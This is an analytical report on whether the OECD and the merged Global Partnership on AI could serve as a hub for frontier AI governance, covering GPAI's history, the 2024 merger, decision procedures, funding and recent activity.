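# The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as a hub for frontier AI governance

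## The OECD and the jobs of a hub for frontier AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Governments use it to compare policies, pool statistics and agree on common standards in fields from tax to education. It extended this work to artificial intelligence in 2019 with its Recommendation on AI. In July 2024, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments had set up separately, merged with the OECD's AI work. The OECD also monitors AI incidents and runs the questionnaire that AI developers use to report on their conduct under the Hiroshima AI Process, a project of the G7 group of large advanced economies.

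Because the OECD houses so much of this work, it is an obvious candidate for the central body, or hub, in the international governance of the most capable AI systems. But most of what it produces is advice, which makes it an odd choice. How much that matters depends on what a hub would have to do.

### How the OECD works

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) opens with the names of twenty governments, among them the United States, Canada and most of western Europe. The aims in its first article are economic: growth, employment, living standards and world trade. The convention mentions science and technology once, as a field in which members promise to encourage research, and no article deals with dangerous technologies. The organisation has nevertheless worked on subjects outside economics. Salzman, who worked in its Environment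 Directorate in the early 1990s, called it "a restricted forum on virtually unrestricted topics" in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* (2011).

The OECD Council is the organisation's top body, with one representative from each member country and one from the European Union. Below it, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*, more than 300 committees and other specialist bodies bring national officials together with people from universities, business and civil society. A secretariat of more than 3,500 people carries out the work from Paris.

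The Convention bars the staff from taking instructions from any government, but this protects how they work more than their choice of subjects. Salzman writes that national officials direct the scope of the research from the outset, and that each directorate takes its work plan from the ministers in its field. He counts this as a strength because it makes the OECD quick and flexible for an international body. But it also means the OECD is unlikely to make much progress on an AI subject that member governments would prefer to avoid.

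Salzman ranks research and networking first among the OECD's roles, ahead of lawmaking. The OECD's *How we work* cites more than 500 major reports and country surveys a year and some 4,000 meetings and other events. When a report changes policy, it often does so through a national ministry. An official who wants a reform that colleagues at home resist can help shape an OECD study, then go back and argue that the OECD has endorsed the idea.

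Under Article 5 of its Convention, the OECD can take Decisions, which bind its members, and make Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD calls a Recommendation a political commitment, and the countries that accept it (its adherents) are expected to do their best to carry it out. The Recommendation on AI is therefore soft law, the usual name for standards that have no legal force but that governments expect one another to follow.

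OECD Decisions bind members only weakly. A Decision does not bind a member that abstains from it, and any member can leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. Salzman adds that Decisions hardly ever provide sanctions for a country that fails to comply.

Soft law can become binding, though. In 1984 the OECD issued the first international instrument on shipments of hazardous waste across borders. It required members only to ensure that affected countries received adequate and timely information, and it recommended that shipments have the prior consent of importing and transit countries. A second instrument, in 1986, prohibited exports to countries outside the OECD without the receiving country's consent. According to Salzman, these instruments served as a template for the Basel Convention, the 1989 United Nations treaty on the waste trade. He also reports numerous problems in implementing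 the OECD rules, so the case is better evidence of the OECD's influence on later law than of its ability to police a trade.

The OECD decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision by objecting. Salzman writes that, in practice, members do not vote until they have negotiated a text that all of them can accept.

The other habit is peer review. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study of the OECD's own practice, defines it as the systematic assessment of a state's performance by other states, to help that state improve its policies and keep to agreed standards. Members of the OECD's committee of aid donors review one another in this way at regular intervals, and the OECD's description of the exercise acknowledges that a country faces no sanctions for ignoring the advice. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms* (2021) attributes whatever force the method has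 to transparency about a state's record, pressure from other governments and the public, and learning during the evaluation. But the developers of frontier AI are mostly companies, and a review of a government reaches them only indirectly.

### Frontier AI and the case for a shared body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the developers who build them. A general-purpose system can write software, answer questions in chemistry and draft a contract, while other systems do a single task, such as reading X-rays. A model at the frontier this year will probably be behind it next year, so a rule tied to a fixed list of models soon covers the wrong ones.

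Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and much-discussed case for international bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such a body would oversee. They used "advanced AI" to mean highly capable, general-purpose systems. Their main argument is that a state cannot protect itself by regulating only the developers on its own soil. People in one country can use a system built in another, and the damage from a cyberattack, a chemical weapon or an accident can cross borders.

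Competition makes this worse because a government that expects large geopolitical gains from AI has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many more actors will be able to build abilities that only a few companies can build at first, and each government will have more foreign developers to worry about. Conflicting national rules can also hurt commerce by slowing the spread of useful systems.

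None of this shows that the shared body should be the OECD, or even that states need one. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI organisations, also discusses alternatives. Large jurisdictions could pass strict domestic laws and rely on their effects abroad. States could also apply existing international law or adapt existing organisations, as they would by making the OECD a hub.

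The review concentrates on new institutions because they might fit the technology better, but it concedes that states now tend to extend existing norms and organisations instead of founding new ones. New institutions can also take decades to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many of the proposals, was founded in 1957, took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Frontier AI will probably need governance sooner than that, which is a good argument for starting with an organisation that already has staff, committees and a budget. The same argument applies equally to a United Nations agency.

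### Seven jobs for a hub

Some proposals would have governments build AI systems together, distribute access to them, or control the supply of chips. Most of the other things people ask of a body that oversees frontier AI fall under seven jobs.

- Scientific assessment: experts from many countries establish what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, so that governments at least argue from the same facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate. AI is a harder subject for such a panel, because scientists agree less about some of the risks and often cannot get at the data they need.
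- Standard setting, which turns agreement about good practice into a text that others can follow. The Codex Alimentarius Commission does it for food, with codes on production, labelling and safety that no one can enforce but that countries recognise across the world. A counterpart for frontier AI might list the dangerous abilities a developer should look for before releasing a model.
- Company disclosure means that developers publish, in a common format, how they find and limit the risks of their systems. The questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process is an existing example, and a voluntary one.
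- Incident reporting collects accounts of what has gone wrong, in comparable form, so that a failure in one country can warn the others. A standardised global database of AI incidents was one of six tasks that Mulgan and others had in mind when they proposed a Global AI Observatory in 2023.
- Model testing: someone other than the developer examines a system and measures what it can do. The OECD has a modest precedent in its safety testing codes for tractors. Writing a test procedure is much easier than running the tests, however, and anyone who wants to test a frontier model needs access to it, along with computing power and skilled engineers.
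- Checking compliance with agreements. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards verifies that states keep their promises about nuclear material. For AI, the methods in *International AI Institutions* range from self-reporting to the detection and inspection of large data centres.
- Response to emergencies, where the point is speed. The World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern, and a convention of 1986 sets out a procedure for early notification of a nuclear accident. The review raises the worry that countermeasures organised internationally could come too late against an AI system already in use.

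These jobs overlap, but their requirements differ so much that an organisation could be excellent at scientific assessment and useless in an emergency. A body can compile a scientific assessment from published work and the goodwill of researchers. Disclosure requires companies to cooperate, and testing requires them to give access to their most valuable product. Compliance checks require an agreement precise enough for breaches to be identified, and states willing to admit inspectors. Emergency response requires staff on call and governments that have agreed in advance who will contact whom.

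In 2023, Ho and colleagues mapped existing international efforts and placed the OECD and GPAI, which were then separate, in the category of building consensus on opportunities and risks. They listed no existing institution for monitoring compliance or for helping countries put standards into practice. The map predates the merger and the Hiroshima questionnaire, so it serves only as a baseline.

### Coordinator or authority

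A "hub" can be either a coordinator or a central authority. With a coordinator, national institutes might test the models, technical bodies write the detailed standards and a scientific panel assess the evidence, while the hub keeps definitions compatible, gathers the results and identifies work that nobody is doing. A central authority makes rules and has the power to enforce them on developers and states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and his co-authors called for the second kind, an international body able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. *International AI Institutions* treats the choice between a tightly centralised institution and one that coordinates the work of others as an open design question.

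The OECD's claim to each of the two roles is different. As a coordinator, it could point to its staff, its statistics, its committees of officials and its record of supplying analysis to the G7 and G20. It also has experience housing specialised organisations, such as the International Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency. The doubts would be whether its experts know enough about frontier models and whether other bodies would accept its lead.

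To act as a central authority, the OECD would have to rely on its Convention, and in particular on the power to make binding Decisions. Every member would have to agree to use that power on a subject over which they compete, or abstain and remain exempt. A Decision would bind only members, which include the United States but not China. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists China as a Key Partner, alongside Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners can take part in policy discussions in OECD bodies but have no member's seat on the Council.

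A small group of like-minded states can often move faster than a worldwide forum, where talks may end in whatever the least willing participant will accept. But its agreements may do little about a risk that comes from outside the group, and states that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to follow it.

The case for the OECD depends on which of the seven jobs it does now, which of the others it could take on, and which countries and companies it could speak for when doing them.

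## From the Global Partnership on AI to the 2024 merger

The OECD owes part of its present role in AI to a project that Canada and France started to create an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea to March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy. On 7 June, the two governments proposed an international study group in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The group would include government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society. It had to be able to work independently, with support from a small permanent structure.

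By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI, and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced its mandate. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, and its analysis would "guide AI policy development". This wording gave experts reason to expect that they would advise on policy, and that expectation later caused trouble.

### American resistance and a new name

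By May 2019 Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country missing.

The Trump administration objected that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation. It had some grounds for suspicion. Andrew Wyckoff, who was the OECD's Director for Science, Technology and Innovation at the time, later wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that Canada and France both saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach.

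The United States changed its mind in May 2020, mainly because of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said in the Associated Press report *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. The day before the G7's technology ministers met to launch the partnership, the White House made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion piece about authoritarian uses of AI during the pandemic. The Americans had also obtained changes to the group's scope. Kratsios told the Associated Press that his side had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

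The word "panel" had also been dropped by then. Wyckoff attributes the new name, Global Partnership on AI, to American membership, saying the administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, G7 leaders acknowledged the partnership under its new name at their Biarritz summit in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. American membership therefore cannot have caused the change, though Canada and France may have dropped the old name to persuade Washington to join.

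Wyckoff also dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, each a year too early. The Government of Canada refers to "Canada's 2018 G7 presidency", and the Biarritz summit took place during France's presidency in 2019. The error doesn't affect his argument about how GPAI worked, but it makes the time from proposal to launch look like three years instead of two.

GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. Its 15 founding members were the European Union and 14 countries, including the whole G7, India, Mexico and Singapore. According to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they aimed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects. The statement left out the earlier promise to guide policy development. The founders hoped only that GPAI's technical work would strengthen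 the evidence on which others based policy.

### One secretariat and two research centres

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat in Paris, though it acknowledged on launch day that the parties had yet to finalise the arrangements (OECD, 2020). Most of the research took place outside the secretariat. A new centre in Montreal, CEIMIA, supported the expert groups on responsible AI and data governance. A second centre, at the French computing research institute Inria in Paris, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

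Member governments sat on a council that took the major decisions, including those on membership. A Steering Committee under the council drew up work plans and set up working groups. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* says the committee originally had five members from government and six from outside it, so experts had real influence over the choice of work. The experts' own *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* described GPAI as "a separate entity from the OECD".

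The two centres' formal role was to give the experts administrative and research support, but Wyckoff writes that in practice they oversaw all the substantive work. The OECD therefore ran the partnership's office without a clear way to contribute to its research, while building up its own AI programme.

### Why the results disappointed

GPAI grew to 29 members, which Wyckoff counts as its clearest success. He blames its limited results on control by the two founders, unstable funding and a disputed mission. He knew GPAI well but was not a neutral observer. His Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, notes that his directorate hosted GPAI and that he oversaw the creation of the OECD's own working party on AI. That working party did much of the work he compares favourably with GPAI's. The GPAI experts and the Montreal centre give a more favourable account of GPAI, but they too have an interest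 in how it is judged.

Wyckoff argues that running the research from Montreal and Paris left institutes in other countries with no good way to take part. Their governments felt that the partnership belonged to Canada and France, and presumably had less reason to put effort into its projects or use the results. Funding patterns partly support his argument. Alan Paic, who headed the secretariat, told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023 that France and Canada had historically provided the baseline budget for projects.

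Inma Martinez, who chaired GPAI's expert group, took the opposite view of the centres at the same session. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), she calls the decentralised arrangement one of the best elements of the partnership's governance, because countries put their own research institutions at its disposal. In December 2023, members appointed a third centre, in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI. But that gave a bigger role to a country that could pay for a centre, and most other members probably could not or would not pay for one.

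CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the period to March 2024, lists collaborations with 23 governments and 203 international partnerships, which is substantial outside involvement for a body supposedly closed to it. However, promoting Quebec and Canadian AI was one of the centre's five strategic objectives, and 56% of the projects it supported involved Canadian experts or organisations. This national focus is normal for a nationally funded institute, but it helps explain why other members might have doubted that the work was fully theirs.

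Wyckoff is less convincing on the details of funding. He writes that it is "nearly impossible" for foreign governments to fund another government's centre. Yet CEIMIA, a non-profit, reports C$3.3 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice and data trusts, and another C$2.1 million over three years for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use sensitive data without exposing it.

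But these grants were for particular projects and did little for GPAI's basic budget. To attract members, its founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Wyckoff says the resulting uncertainty caused frequent staff turnover and made the partnership lose its early momentum. He estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. CEIMIA had obtained a little over C$7.7 million in outside funding since it began, enough to cover about one year at that level. As late as October 2023, Paic was still describing a pooled project fund, open to contributions from every member, as yet to come.

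The dispute over GPAI's mission probably did more damage than either. According to Wyckoff, experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted from the start that officials should handle policy, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated, and the result was "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents.

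Members and experts never fully settled the question. Martinez said in 2023 that the governments had asked for solutions that went beyond policy, but that experts also advised on policy and were to find standards for everyone to agree on. Kratsios had ruled out standard setting in 2020. In July 2024 the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) still described GPAI as an initiative for "cooperation and policy coordination".

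"Dearth" may be too harsh if it refers to quantity. CEIMIA counts 50 deliverables from 28 projects in its own portfolio and GPAI's, and classes 34 as real-world, applied work. They include a demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology and a framework for comparing countries' approaches to AI regulation. CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective* describes another GPAI project, in which experts mentored five teams on applying responsible AI principles as their systems grew. One report dealt with a problem of frontier AI. In it, the experts proposed that developers releasing a new foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses) should also provide a way to detect text written by it.

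The number of deliverables is a poor guide to whether ministries used them. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee, told the 2023 session that members had identified getting GPAI's message to the rest of the world as one of its challenges. Contact between the experts and the governments they were meant to help also seems to have been weak. In September 2023, when GPAI was more than three years old, CEIMIA and Inria brought 19 experts and 59 government delegates to Montreal for a two-day workshop. Martinez called it a success because people felt that governments and experts were working together in the same room for the first time.

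These projects also do not amount to the scientific assessment that Canada and France had in mind in 2018. The founders had given up much of that ambition before GPAI opened, so its record is weak evidence on whether an IPCC for AI could work. The record is more useful for showing what happens when governments agree to start a body without agreeing on its purpose.

### The hosting talks and the choice of 7 March

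GPAI's place at the OECD depended on a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD that ran only to December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a replacement that year but failed. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), a concept note the secretariat wrote at the members' request, reports the failure but does not explain it. Members then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a lasting arrangement.

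At the December 2023 GPAI summit in New Delhi, ministers said they were dedicated to strengthening the partnership's "unique and independent identity". At the time, it had no agreed host beyond June 2024. The summit also welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. The group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024.

On 7 March the group put two options to the Executive Council, where member governments met at working level. GPAI could keep its governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The existing arrangement, in which the OECD hosted a separate GPAI, was no longer an option. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership at the same meeting.

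Moving out would have kept GPAI a separate organisation, with its own council and its own say over who joined. Its experts would have kept their place on the Steering Committee, where they held six of the twelve seats by 2023; the equivalent body in the merged partnership makes no decisions. Countries outside the OECD would also have made up a larger share of the membership. They were six of GPAI's 28 members before the merger, which added 16 OECD countries and left them as six of 44.

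The cost of moving out is harder to establish because the concept note contains no estimate for it. GPAI would have needed a new host that could legally employ staff and hold money, in under four months. It would also have lost the savings from merging two overlapping secretariats. The contribution to the secretariat was €54,000 under the old arrangement, while the proposed fee in the merged partnership was €20,000 for members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget. If Wyckoff's minimum for a new body is right, splitting it equally among 29 members would have cost each roughly US$170,000 to US$240,000 a year. A small secretariat might have cost much less, but governments that had failed to agree on hosting terms were unlikely to agree to pay more.

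The benefits of a secretariat outside the OECD are also doubtful. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), an article in *Nature*, had urged governments to support the planned panel and shield it from undue influence. A separate secretariat might have been freer to take up subjects that OECD members preferred to avoid. But it would have answered to much the same governments, and the partnership would still have had the same two founders at the centre of its research and no settled mission. Although the concept note came from OECD staff, who had a stake in the outcome, the case for the joint partnership looks stronger to an outsider, at least for a body whose members wanted to spend little.

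### The New Delhi declaration

The remaining arguments were about who would have power in the joint partnership. The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the text clarify the role of the research centres. One member, unnamed in the concept note, then asked for further wording on equal treatment and budget oversight. Macron and Trudeau discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in Italy that month, according to Science Business' *Franco-Canadian GPAI and OECD announce ‘integrated partnership’* (2024). On 26 June, with two days left in the hosting arrangement, the Executive Council approved a final version and sent it to ministers. They had until 28 June to comment, and silence would count as approval.

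Ministers meeting in New Delhi on 3–4 July announced "an integrated partnership with the OECD" in GPAI's *New Delhi Declaration* (2024), where they also recalled their pledge of an independent identity for GPAI. All OECD and GPAI countries would take part on an equal footing and decide by consensus on new members and priorities for the work.

Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science Business that the merger gave the AI policy effort "an institutional home" and that lower administrative costs should make it cheaper for developing countries to join. Science Business itself wrote that the merger made GPAI "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries outside the OECD could have a say on policy.

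In 2020 the United States agreed to join GPAI only once it was clear that other bodies, including the OECD, would make the policy. Four years later GPAI moved into the OECD, which gave its experts a route to the officials who draft OECD standards. Canada and France kept their centres, which they would continue to fund themselves. GPAI's website soon carried a notice that it would no longer be updated, and referred visitors to the OECD's website.

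## How the merged partnership decides, works and is funded

When governments merged GPAI with the OECD's AI work, they also settled the old dispute over whether GPAI's experts should make policy. Officials now make the decisions, and experts advise them. Most of the rules are in a concept note that the secretariat wrote in June 2024 and ministers annexed to the New Delhi Declaration.

### The governing bodies

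The Plenary is the partnership's main working body and includes all 46 member countries and the European Union, according to OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. It meets at least twice a year to adopt the programme of work and the budget, admit new members and approve anything the partnership publishes in its own name. It decides by consensus, so any member, large or small, can block a report. Business groups, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend as observers, who can argue their views but cannot block a decision. OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database* lists the partnership as "non-binding", so even a unanimous Plenary cannot oblige a government or a company to do anything.

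The GPAI Council brings the same members together at ministerial level. Under GPAI's concept note, it sets the general direction of the work and endorses the Plenary's decisions, such as those on new members and reports. Ministers were meant to meet once a year and adopt a statement or declaration each time. They give the partnership visibility, while officials in the Plenary do most of the negotiating.

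A Steering Group meets about once a month between Plenaries to prepare proposals. It cannot make decisions, but its members can influence which proposals reach the Plenary and in what form. The members are interested governments, the observer groups, the three research centres and the co-chairs of the expert working groups, and any of them may propose a project. The Plenary chooses the group each year. A government without a seat may see a proposal only after others have shaped it, but it keeps its veto.

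The expert community has more than 500 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. It combines the original GPAI's experts with the OECD's own network. Members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others when a discipline or region is missing. Experts serve without time limits. They have no say in the final decision, but the co-chairs of their working groups attend both the Plenary and the Steering Group, where they can defend drafts to the governments that will judge them.

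The secretariat is part of the OECD. It convenes meetings, drafts documents and runs the databases. Because the Plenary meets rarely, its officials probably have more influence over the wording of a report than most governments do.

The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo no longer control the partnership's research, but they still have a good deal of freedom to run their own. Each has a seat on the Steering Group and attends the Plenary as an observer. They can propose practical projects to the Plenary, and they can also work outside the agreed programme under a separate "affiliated" brand. The secretariat informs members of this affiliated work and they have three weeks to comment, but the partnership does not fund it. OECD officials told Science Business that each government would continue to decide the role of its own centre.

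### From outline to publication

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are among the partnership's current subjects. A report on them would go through six steps under the concept note:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on it too.
4. The secretariat writes the full report, again in consultation with the experts.
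5. The Plenary either asks for changes or approves and "declassifies" the report, the OECD's term for releasing a document to the public.
6. The secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

The note fixes only some of the timing. Delegates receive papers three weeks before a Plenary, and Plenaries are roughly six months apart. If the outline took four weeks, including a Steering Group meeting, and just met the deadline for papers, members would discuss it seven weeks after work began. The full report could reach them at the following Plenary, 26 weeks later, for a total of 33 weeks, or between seven and eight months. If any government wanted changes that needed another meeting, the total would rise to 59 weeks. Just missing the deadline for the outline would add up to six months.

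The Plenary may decide between meetings by written procedure, which can shorten this a lot. The concept note sets no minimum period for the procedure. With three weeks for each round and eight weeks to write a fairly short report, the process would take about 18 weeks. Governments can move faster still. In June 2024, ministers had two days to object to the merger plan itself. But written procedure also needs consensus, and a government that dislikes a text can presumably force a discussion by withholding approval.

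Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would probably change several times while a report was being prepared.

| Route to approval | Time from start of outline | Changes of lead at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure throughout | about 18 weeks | 2 or 3 |
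| Two Plenaries, no objection | about 33 weeks | 4 or 5 |
| Three Plenaries, after a request for changes | about 59 weeks | about 8 |

The comparison makes the process look worse than it is, because the secretariat can keep updating a draft until it sends the papers out. If members approve the report at once, its evidence may be only a few weeks old. The bigger problem is that the report's question may be out of date. Members will have commented on the outline months earlier, when a different model was in the lead, and a new kind of risk may not fit it. This would hardly affect a study of how governments organise model testing, but a report on the most dangerous abilities of current systems could easily be out of date when it appeared.

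Some other products need much less agreement. To hold a workshop, the secretariat only has to inform the Steering Group and the Plenary. For a database, the secretariat seeks the Plenary's comments before the launch, then updates it and reports regularly to members. The partnership could therefore record a new model or incident within days, while agreeing on an opinion about it would take months. This makes the OECD better suited to collecting information about frontier AI than to giving timely judgements that 47 members have to endorse.

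Consensus also affects what a report can contain. A finding that an American company had weak safeguards would need the consent of the United States. Even if no government used its veto, the secretariat would have a reason to write cautiously, because a single objection could delay the report by six months.

### How far equal footing goes

The concept note promises "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. Eight members are outside the OECD. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were members at the merger, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD's history of its AI work.

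The promise seems to hold fairly well inside the partnership. These eight countries have the same power as the others over the work programme, the budget, new members and the release of documents, and they can also serve as chair. The transition plan paired India with Slovakia for the rest of 2024 and gave Serbia one of the two chairs for 2025. Singapore's minister co-chaired the GPAI Council with Korea's in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). When the secretariat wrote the concept note, the OECD was also arranging for nationals of all members to be eligible for secretariat jobs.

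OECD members gave up some control over the OECD's AI programme, which they used to run among themselves. India can now hold up a GPAI report that all 38 of them want. They could presumably take the subject to a purely OECD committee, but the result would not carry the partnership's name or have India's agreement.

Members are less equal where the partnership depends on the OECD. It operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. Members can agree on their own working methods, but those outside the OECD do not have an equal part in writing the OECD's rules. The Plenary approves the partnership's budget on the understanding that it will form part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's own members decide.

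The difference matters most for standards. If the Plenary were considering guidance on how companies should test AI agents, Brazil could change or block the text on the same terms as the United States. If the Plenary approved the guidance and governments then wanted to turn it into an OECD Recommendation, the OECD Council would make the final decision. The United States has a seat on the Council and Brazil does not, so Brazil could not block the Recommendation, though it could choose whether to adhere to it.

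Wyckoff says in his Brookings article that one of the main benefits of the merger is that GPAI's work feeds directly into OECD soft law. The experts benefit from this, but governments outside the OECD benefit less, because they can influence an early draft of a standard without having any part in the decision on the final one.

Under the concept note, the chair is also expected to pay for the Council meeting, which could easily cost more than a year's membership. Members can make other arrangements, though. In February 2026, India hosted the meeting that Korea and Singapore chaired.

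### Who pays

Only members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget owe the annual fee of €20,000, which is well under half the old contribution. The eight countries outside the OECD together pay €160,000 a year. The European Union does not appear on the OECD's scale of national contributions, so it may owe the fee too, which would bring the total to €180,000.

The fees would cover about 4% of the US$5 million a year that Wyckoff considers the minimum for a new international body. Reaching that sum would take more than 200 paying countries, which exceeds the United Nations' 193 members. The fee makes joining cheap, which was one aim of the merger, but provides very little funding for the work.

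The partnership can manage on such low fees because it did not have to build a new organisation. It uses the OECD's existing arrangements for meetings, communications and accounts, and relies mainly on the core budget for the OECD's AI programme, which all OECD members pay into. Under a rule the OECD (2008) adopted, they split 30% of their assessed contributions equally and the rest according to capacity to pay.

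The OECD's core budget for all its work was €229.9 million in 2024, according to its *Member countries' budget contributions*. A further €122.1 million went to programmes that only some members take part in. These totals don't separate out AI spending, so they don't show whether the partnership reaches Wyckoff's minimum. The partnership may need less than that, given how much it shares with the rest of the OECD.

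Members can also voluntarily fund particular projects. Germany, for example, has led and supported an OECD programme on AI, work and skills since 2020. Wyckoff expects the combination of regular dues and voluntary contributions to give GPAI stability and the flexibility to move quickly. The dues are an improvement on the first GPAI's finances. Voluntary funding is less reliable, and governments are likely to spend it on subjects that already interest them, so a project on a risk that rich members would rather not discuss might have to compete for core funds.

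The United States is by far the largest contributor, providing 18.3% of the core budget in 2023, more than Japan and Germany combined. If the same share applied in 2024, the American contribution was about €42 million, while Estonia's, at 0.8%, was a little under €2 million. These payments fund the whole organisation, so they can't be compared directly with a €20,000 fee for GPAI. If the United States stopped paying, the AI programme would have to compete with work on tax, education and trade for the remaining money, and fees from any plausible number of new GPAI members could not make up the difference.

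American funding for international bodies has become less dependable. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes*, report that many of them fared badly in the 2025 fiscal year. This does not establish that the OECD was among them, and a 2023 scale of contributions does not cover later years.

US commitment to the partnership is also hard to judge. GPAI still lists the United States as a member, and Michael Kratsios, who spoke for Washington when it joined in 2020, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026), he met Korea's science minister on the sidelines of the February meeting. They discussed their countries' AI policies and a bilateral technology deal, so their talk is weak evidence of commitment to the partnership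 itself.

### What the partnership has done since the merger

The most recent declaration in OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is the one ministers adopted in Belgrade in December 2024. The New Delhi meeting of 20 February 2026, held alongside India's AI Impact Summit, ended instead with a summary by the two co-chairs. Chairs can usually write a summary without every government agreeing to each line, so it commits ministers to less than a declaration would. There may be an innocent explanation for the change, such as a lack of time to negotiate.

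According to the summary, ministers highlighted several projects as priorities:

- more tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment;
- a more accessible and widely used version of the Hiroshima reporting framework;
- further analysis of new developments, including AI agents;
- additional open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI;
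- a policy toolkit, which GPAI is developing together with countries and organisations outside its membership;
- research on AI in agriculture and other priority sectors.

The data on computing capacity, the Hiroshima framework and the analysis of agents bear directly on frontier AI. They serve two of a hub's jobs, scientific assessment and company disclosure. The list includes no model testing, compliance checks or emergency preparation. Much of the rest of the list would help governments that mainly want to use AI well. That is a sensible programme for 47 members, most of which have no frontier developer of their own, but it makes frontier AI one subject among many.

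Ministers also praised GPAI's "growing relevance and influence", and the summary cites countries' interest in joining as support. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at that meeting. Growing membership shows that governments think a seat is worth €20,000, but it is not evidence that GPAI's work has changed any law or company's practice.

The research centres have remained active too. In May 2026 they held a two-day workshop in Brazil, with CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, as lead organiser. It drew 75 officials and experts from more than fifteen countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Attendance was about the same as at the 2023 Montreal workshop. Participants looked for projects on AI literacy, international cooperation, data sovereignty and the range of cultures and languages in AI models.

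CEIMIA adds that these topics reflect Canadian priorities, including parts of Canada's coming national AI strategy, and that it plans to align its future work with that strategy. Other members complained about this sort of national steering in the first GPAI. It probably does less harm now, because the centres no longer oversee the partnership's main research and other governments can ignore work that carries the affiliated label. But some of the most practical work associated with GPAI still depends on what three governments want to fund.

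GPAI met again at the OECD in Paris on 9–11 June 2026. According to a Saudi report carried by HeadTopics (2026), this was the partnership's fifth meeting. If the count refers to Plenaries since the merger, members have kept to their plan of meeting at least twice a year. Sessions covered AI governance, putting the OECD principles into practice and the partnership's own future. Saudi Arabia, attending for the first time as a member, asked for practical tools that allow for different national priorities, and for AI systems that serve more languages, including Arabic. On the last day, Project Liberty Institute (2026) presented its work with venture capital firms and their investors on responsible AI investing, at the invitation of the OECD and GPAI.

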